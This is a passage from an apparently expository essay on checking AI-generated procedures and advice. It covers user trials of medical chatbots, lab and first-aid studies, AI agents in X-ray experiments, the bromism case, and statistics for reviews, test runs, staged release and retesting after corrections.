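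Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, but it was compared with each AI model separately, which may understate how much the models helped as a group. Still, Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach some skills better than text, such as keeping a sample clean or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. During the trial, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

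The models date from mid-2025. GPT-5 became available to participants only in August, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. Current models are far more capable, so these percentages are a poor estimate of what beginners could do with AI now. The trial also tested access to AI rather than any particular procedure. Participants could ask follow-up questions, search the web and start again, whereas someone using a fixed text has to work with what it contains.

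### Medical chatbots and the people who use them

A model can also do well alone but badly when people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured this gap with 1,298 people in Britain. Each person read a description of a medical problem, named the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups consulted a chatbot, and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home. The study tested advice rather than procedures, but someone giving first aid has to make the same kind of choice before starting.

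The researchers also gave each model the full description without a user:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one to a user | Chose the right action when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right action. The group without a chatbot gave the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

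Information was lost both from user to chatbot and from chatbot to user. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and the user supplied more later in only seven of these. Even when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, users often left it out of their answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users had little success in picking out the correct ones. Two users described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

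Testing instructions on AI models that simulate users would be much cheaper than testing them on people. Bean and colleagues tried this and found that the simulated users did better than real ones, and that their scores varied less and were only weakly related to people's scores. Exam questions predicted people's scores no better. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a topic while people using it scored below 20%. The models in the study are old, and a newer one might ask better questions, but developers still have to observe people using a model's advice to find out whether they can use it.

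### First aid without a patient

Most research on AI first-aid instructions evaluates only the text. *HandsOnAid* (2026) describes a small model that runs on a phone without a network, for use after an earthquake or at sea. AI judges graded its answers to 41 emergency questions. The researchers included 45 control answers to check that the judges followed the scoring rules. A medical professional also graded 40 answers and gave similar scores. These checks are sensible for a text review, but nobody tested the answers by following them to bandage a wound or turn a patient.

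The same is true of the test in which the ChatCPR system beat emergency dispatchers. According to UC San Diego, researchers compared ChatCPR's instructions with those dispatchers gave in 12 recorded emergency calls. ChatCPR covered 100% of the basic points and 99% of a longer list, while the dispatchers covered 85% and 63%. But the dispatchers were talking to frightened people in real emergencies, and no bystander pressed on a chest while following ChatCPR. A complete set of instructions might work less well if it takes longer to hear. The researchers want further tests of whether people can easily follow the system in chaotic conditions.

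Reviewers found little better evidence. de Raad, Chakroun-Walha and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation training*, searched six databases up to July 2025 and found 15 relevant studies. Only one was a randomised comparison with ordinary teaching, and it tested nursing students' care plans. Several others used cameras or sensors to measure compressions. None had people follow a chatbot's instructions on a manikin. The review was about training, so it may have missed a trial of emergency guidance, and one may have been published since.

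Such a trial would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could randomly assign untrained people to a chatbot, a dispatcher or no help, and use the manikin to record the delay before the first compression and the depth and rate of compressions. The measurements would be blind because the manikin would record them the same way for every group.

### Improving a procedure by measuring its results

Measured results can be used to improve a procedure as well as to accept or reject it. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio on a routine method for copying DNA. GPT-5 proposed new versions of one stage in batches of eight to ten. Scientists tested each batch and uploaded the results, and the model used the best of these to propose the next batch. After five rounds and 44 versions, the scientists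 combined the best version with an improved second stage, which came from a separate set of 13 proposals. The combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard method from the same amount of starting material.

The scientists measured each version only once in the first screening. When they retested the best eight from the main series, many showed smaller effects, as chance alone would tend to produce. If all 44 versions were really no better than the standard method, and single measurements varied with a standard deviation of 20%, the luckiest of the 44 would still look about 44% better on average. Anyone who tests many variants therefore has to retest the winners. Here, one version from the fifth round reproduced its first result, and the 79-fold figure comes from three independent repeats of the final experiment.

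Most of the gain came from handling the cells in a way that laboratories generally avoid because they regard such cells as fragile. An expert reviewer might well have rejected that step. When a trial is cheap and safe, as this one was, it can correct a reviewer who wrongly rejects a step as well as one who wrongly accepts it.

To find out why the new version of the first stage worked, the scientists also tested it without the new ingredients. The improvement disappeared, so the changes in temperature and timing alone couldn't explain it.

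A robot then carried out an earlier version of the procedure. It improved on the standard method by a factor of 2.1, close to the 2.4 that people had achieved. But its absolute yield was about a tenth of theirs, possibly because it handled liquids and temperatures less precisely. The robot's run would have met a success criterion of "twice as good as the standard method" but might have failed one based on the number of copies. A procedure that has worked for one operator needs another test when a different person or machine takes over.

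OpenAI was testing its own model and says that the gains are specific to this set-up. The result doesn't contradict the trial with novices, because here trained scientists worked on a method they already knew, they had a single number to improve, and the model received the best results of each round before it proposed the next.

### Looking at the output

Some laboratories cannot repeat a run, because time on a large X-ray source is scarce and measuring a sample can alter it. People therefore have to catch faults during the experiment. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-Ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept complete records of three experiments in which one scientist guided a team of AI agents. Over more than 50 hours, the agents operated the instrument, analysed the data and chose where on a film of tiny particles to measure next.

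In the third experiment, the measuring points were supposed to be as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent checked the setting and confirmed that it was correct, but the scientist saw from a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The program wasn't applying the setting, and another agent repaired the code. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong one of two structures in the sample, and that the analysis was reporting directions for places where the data had no valid signal.

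In each case the agents had been working from settings, code and logs, while the scientist looked at what the experiment had produced. A procedure can include steps for checking what was produced. For example, it can follow "Set the spacing to 0.01 mm" with "Plot the first 20 points and check that some are 0.01 mm apart", so that the reader checks the result as well as changing the setting. Similarly, placing a test order shows more about the shop's maintenance mode than looking at the switch that turns it on.

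The scientist made mistakes too, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten, and the agents caught both. Between 59% and 68% of all corrections involved more than one participant. Luthra and colleagues used an AI model to trace who had introduced and caught each error, with checks by people and other models. The percentages are approximate and come from one scientist at one instrument.

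### Harm that appears after months

In 2025, doctors reported the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months replacing table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he had bought online. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that he then arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. He had bromism, which is poisoning from too much bromide. The doctors couldn't verify what ChatGPT had told him, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, so the case can't show whether the advice was wrong or he misapplied it.

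It does show how a short trial could miss a serious fault. *Severe Withdrawal Symptoms and Pseudohyperchloremia Induced by Bromvalerylurea*, a report on a different patient, gives the half-life of bromide as about 10 to 12 days. With a 12-day half-life and the same intake every day, the level after *t* days is 1 − 2^(−*t*/12) of its eventual maximum, or 6% after one day, 33% after a week and 99% after three months. Volunteers who tried the diet for a day would probably have reported that they felt well and that the food tasted slightly odd.

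A badly chosen test could have made matters worse. Bromide makes chloride levels look too high on common blood tests. Someone who used such a test to check the diet might have concluded that the man was still eating too much salt and advised him to be stricter.

A longer trial would have poisoned the volunteers. A pharmacist could instead have stopped the plan at the desk check by asking what happens to bromide in the body when someone eats it instead of salt. When an expert finds no such danger but can't rule out a slow effect, the trial needs a final check long after the last step, and participants need a way to report problems until then.

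## How much review and testing is enough

A pharmacist could have stopped the bromide diet with one question, but a particular pharmacist might not ask it. Before relying on a reviewer or a test, it helps to know how many faults each one misses.

### Measuring a reviewer with seeded faults

A seeded fault is an error that someone puts into a text on purpose to measure how many errors a reviewer catches. Suppose an organisation puts 20 seeded faults into a set of procedures and the reviewer finds 12, a detection rate of 60%. The reviewer also finds 9 real faults. If those 9 are also 60% of the real faults, there are 9 / 0.6 = 15 in all, and 6 are still in the text.

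This estimate is rough because a reviewer who finds 12 of 20 seeded faults could have a true detection rate from about 39% to 78%, which would put the number of real faults between about 12 and 23. If the reviewer found 48 of 80, the range for real faults would narrow to about 13 to 18.

The seeded faults also have to be as hard to find as the real ones. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces the method to Harlan Mills's 1972 proposal for software, and cites later critics who argued that seeded faults are much easier to find. If a reviewer finds 60% of the seeded faults but only 30% of the real ones, 9 real finds would lead to an estimate of 15 real faults when there are actually 30. The best seeded faults are therefore copies of faults that earlier tests or accidents revealed, such as a missing waiting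 time or two steps in the wrong order.

To measure a false acceptance rate, the organisation has to count whole procedures instead of single faults, because one missed fault can make a procedure fail. It should mix in some sound procedures, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. It also needs a list of every seeded fault, so that none ends up in a procedure people use.

### Comparing two reviewers

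A second method, capture-recapture, needs no planted errors. Biologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many in a second catch have marks. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, date its use in software inspections to 1992.

Suppose one reviewer finds 10 faults, another finds 8 without seeing the first list, and 5 faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the faults that the first reviewer found, so the second reviewer's 8 are probably about half of all the faults. The estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, or 10 × 8 / 5 = 16. Together the reviewers found 10 + 8 − 5 = 13 different faults, which leaves about 3 unfound.

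Changing the overlap by one fault changes the estimate a great deal. With 4 faults in common, the estimate is 20 faults, with 6 still to be found, but with 6 in common it is about 13, with 1 still to be found. With none in common, the formula gives no estimate, though two long lists with no overlap suggest that many faults remain.

### Faults that are hard for everyone

Both methods give estimates that are too low when some faults are hard for every reviewer to find. Suppose a set of procedures has 10 easy faults, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 10 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, two reviewers each find 9 easy faults and 1 hard one. They have 8.2 faults in common, nearly all easy, so the estimate is 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12. About 8 faults remain, nearly all hard, but the review looks complete because the reviewers have found almost 12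 different faults between them.

Seeded faults have a similar weakness, because people can plant only the faults they think of. An administrator who has never seen a late payment confirmation won't plant a fault that depends on one.

The two-reviewer estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on quantities and the other on the order of the steps, their lists will overlap very little even when they have found nearly everything.

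Briand and colleagues tested such estimates on software requirements documents that professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had reviewed. One, for a cash machine, was 17 pages long and had 29 known faults. For every possible group of reviewers, they combined the reviewers' lists of faults and compared the resulting estimates with the known totals. The estimates were usually too low, and no formula was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers. With four or more, formulas that allow for some faults being harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that the method underestimates the remaining faults when its assumptions don't hold.

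Faults in requirements documents, like those in procedures, vary in how hard they are to find. With only two reviewers, a high estimate of the remaining faults is a good reason to review again, but a low one is not a good reason to stop.

### What an approval is worth

We can use a reviewer's error rates to estimate how likely an approved procedure is to be faulty. Suppose that 30 of 100 procedures are faulty and that reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones. In a study by Wen and colleagues, reviewers accepted 41.0% of a model's wrong answers before it was trained and 65.1% afterward, and we can use these figures as two possible false acceptance rates. They come from questions about long passages, not procedures, and the other numbers here are illustrative.

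| | False acceptance 41.0% | False acceptance 65.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty procedures accepted | 30 × 0.410 = 12.3 | 30 × 0.651 = 19.5 |
| Sound procedures accepted | 70 × 0.9 = 63 | 70 × 0.9 = 63 |
| All procedures accepted | 75.3 | 82.5 |
| Faulty share of those accepted | 16% | 24% |

In the second case, review only reduces the faulty share from 30% to 24%. If a second reviewer has the same error rates and the two reviewers' errors are independent, accepting only what both approve leaves 19.5 × 0.651 = 12.7 faulty procedures and 63 × 0.9 = 56.7 sound ones, so 18% are faulty. Another option is to run each procedure the first reviewer approved. If the run catches 80% of the faulty ones and passes all the sound ones, 3.9 faulty and 63 sound procedures remain, so 6% are faulty.

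These results depend heavily on how many procedures were faulty to begin with:

| Faulty before review | One reviewer (41.0%) | One reviewer (65.1%) | Two reviewers (65.1% each) | One reviewer (65.1%) and a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 16% | 24% | 18% | 6% |
| 50% | 31% | 42% | 34% | 13% |

An organisation can estimate its own starting figure by testing a random sample of procedures before anyone reviews them. The share of sound procedures that reviewers accept matters less, since lowering it from 90% to 70% would raise the 24% only to 28%.

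The calculation for two reviewers is optimistic because it assumes that they miss faults independently. People can miss the same faults, as the AI judges in Ghafouri's study did. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's paper, makes the same assumption when it calculates that two tools that each find 55% of errors would find about 80% together. In the worst case, the second reviewer accepts every faulty procedure that the first accepted but still rejects 10% of the remaining sound ones, which raises the faulty share of accepted procedures from 24% to 26%.

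The 80% for the run is also only an assumption. A run with no customers would miss every fault like the shop's. But a run needs to catch only about 28% of the faulty procedures to match the independent second reviewer. Testers can measure the true figure by planting faults in procedures known to work and counting how many the runs expose.

### What runs without failure prove

If a procedure fails in 10% of runs, the chance that 30 independent runs all succeed is 0.9 to the power 30, or about 4%. Thirty successes are therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 10%. After *n* runs without failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For more than about 30 runs, this limit is close to 3 divided by *n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this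 rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

| Runs without failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The limit is the highest failure rate that the test runs can't rule out, not the most likely rate. A procedure that has worked 30 times in a row may never fail, but its failure rate could also be just under 10%.

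If some runs fail, the tester needs more runs in total to support the same claim. *CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a way to test automated control systems, gives the number of runs needed to show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. It takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. The tester has to choose the number of runs before testing starts. Someone who adds runs after each failure until the result looks good enough has more than a 10% chance of passing a procedure that should fail.

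When there isn't yet enough evidence to choose "pass" or "fail", *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, allows a verdict of "inconclusive". In one example, an agent had to succeed at least 85% of the time. After 50 runs, its true success rate could still have been as low as 78.9%, so the verdict was inconclusive.

These limits apply only to conditions like those in the test. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, the rule can also apply to subgroups of patients, such as one age group. The same is true of procedures. If only 6 of the shop's 30 runs had customers placing orders, the limit for a busy shop comes from those 6 runs and is 39%, not 10%.

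The runs also have to be independent, and software tests often aren't. Thirty runs from the same snapshot, with the same data and no customers, are little better than one. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that assuming independence can make the results look far too good, because unreliable software can still be very likely to pass many related tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that testers need other evidence to rule this out. For the shop, the tester could show that the runs differed in their data, number of customers and connection speed.

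Testing each step separately is another risk. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task, in which testers start the agent from a prepared state at each stage. In one example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports a claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

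Both claims also assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the prepared states, and the test can't confirm this. Someone who tests a procedure one step at a time makes a similar assumption. If the shop's tester prepared a complete new database before trying step 8, steps 8 to 11 would all work, even though the earlier steps never produce one.

### Deciding how much to do

When money can make up for a failure, a test is worth running if it is expected to save more than it costs. If 24% of approved procedures are faulty and a test run catches 80% of those, it prevents a failure about 19% of the time. The run is then worth paying for if a failure would cost more than about five times as much as the run. If only 7.4% of approved procedures are faulty, a failure would have to cost more than about 17 times as much as the run. The same calculation can show whether an expert's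 fee is worth paying.

When failures cause permanent harm, averages are a bad guide, so the organisation should first decide what failure rate it could accept, then work out whether testing can show that the procedure's rate is below that. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly recommends setting minimum results before the runs begin, and says more runs may be warranted where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences. It also keeps the measures separate, so that a bad score on one is visible even when the others are good.

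A workable rule combines the cost of failure, whether anyone can undo it, and the cost of testing:

| A failure would be | If testing is cheap | If testing is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and easy to undo | Try the procedure on a small part of the job | Check for visible faults, then use it and watch the result |
| Costly but possible to undo | Get an expert review, then run it under varied conditions | Get an expert review, then supervise the first real use |
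| Serious and permanent | Get an expert review, test until the limit is low enough, and add a separate safeguard | Change the procedure so that a failure can be undone, or don't use it |

Suppose a club secretary asks a model how to print 200 address labels from a membership list. If the steps are faulty, the club loses a few pounds' worth of label sheets, and the secretary notices at once. An expert review would cost more than the wasted sheets. The secretary can instead print one page on plain paper, hold it against a label sheet to check the spacing, and count the addresses to make sure none are missing.

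Suppose a hospital asks a model how to dilute a concentrated medicine for newborn babies. A tenfold error could kill a baby, so a pharmacist should compare the steps with the manufacturer's instructions, and technicians should then prepare test doses for a laboratory to measure. Even if 300 test doses are all correct, the failure rate could be as high as 1%, which would mean up to 20 dangerous errors a year at a hospital that prepares 2,000 doses. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 test doses, all correct.

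Testing alone can't provide enough assurance here. The hospital also needs a safeguard that catches a wrong dose before it reaches a baby, such as a second person who independently calculates and checks every dose. It could instead buy the medicine already diluted, which removes the need for the procedure. If it can do neither, it shouldn't use the steps.

The shop is somewhere between these cases, and its owner can reduce the stakes by making a failure reversible, which often takes much less work than proving that it won't happen. If the owner saves a copy of the old database before step 12, someone can still recover the missing orders after a failure.

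### Releasing in stages and monitoring

An organisation that will use a procedure many times can limit the damage from any remaining fault by starting with a few uses. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this staged approach for self-driving cars. Safe driving in each stage supports firmer predictions about the next.

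Suppose a hosting company wants to move 200 shops with a corrected version of the twelve steps. It could move 2 shops, then 18 more, then 40, then the rest, stopping whenever an order goes missing. After 20 successful moves, the upper limit on the failure rate is still about 14%, which would mean about 25 failures among the other 180 shops. After 60, the limit is about 5%. The early stages should include some busy shops, because 20 successful moves of quiet shops are weak evidence that busy ones will move successfully.

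Monitoring has to check for the failure directly. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A hosting company that waits for complaints isn't looking very thoroughly, because some customers won't notice a missing order for days and others won't complain. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators advise against using voluntary reports to work out how common a drug's side effects are. Instead of relying on complaints, the company should compare the orders in both databases after every move.

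It should also decide in advance who can halt the moves and for what reasons. A new version of PostgreSQL or a change of payment company is a good reason to return to the test environment, even if every move so far has worked.

### Testing again after a correction

Correcting a fault found through testing or monitoring can introduce another. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, measured something similar in medical decisions. AI systems worked through patients' cases in stages, choosing tests and treatments with only the information available at each stage. The researchers then had each system continue from its first error several times, with different feedback. People with clinical backgrounds rated what followed 150 of these errors, and senior physicians settled the raters' largest disagreements.

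| Feedback | First error resolved | New potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| An instruction to reconsider | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| A specific correction with reasons | 73.6% | 30.2% |

An instruction to reconsider helped little more than no feedback. Specific corrections resolved most errors, but new, potentially unsafe problems also followed them more often. Only 39.6% of the cases given a specific correction ended with the error resolved, a defensible decision and no new unsafe problem.

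The raters judged that only 9% of the corrections themselves introduced a new risk. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems sometimes kept following a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Claims that the new evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after a specific correction, compared with 13% after an instruction to reconsider.

The percentages don't apply directly to written procedures, because a hospital case keeps changing while a procedure stays the same until someone edits it. Some new problems in the study also appeared without any feedback, and clinicians disagreed a good deal about which decisions were potentially harmful. But the study is still a good reason to check more than the corrected step.

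In the shop's case, a reviewer who writes "orders placed during step 5 will be lost" helps a model much more than one who writes "try again". The model might then fix the order of the steps but also shorten the wait in step 12 from seven days to one, so that the owner would erase the old database before a failure in a weekly sales report could show up. A program that compares the two versions word by word would show the shorter wait.

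The tester should then repeat the failed run to see whether the correction works, and the successful runs to see whether it has broken anything. At least one run should use conditions that the model hasn't seen.

The earlier successes came from testing the old version. Suppose that version failed once in 20 runs, and the tester wants to show with 90% confidence that the new one fails less than 5% of the time. Starting again would take 45 runs without failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) discusses a more cautious option for safety-critical software, which is to count the old failure and assume that the fix changed nothing. By the figures in *CORE-RL*, the tester would then need 77 runs in all, or 57 more, with no further failures. A new version that completed those 57 runs would also pass the 45-run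 test.
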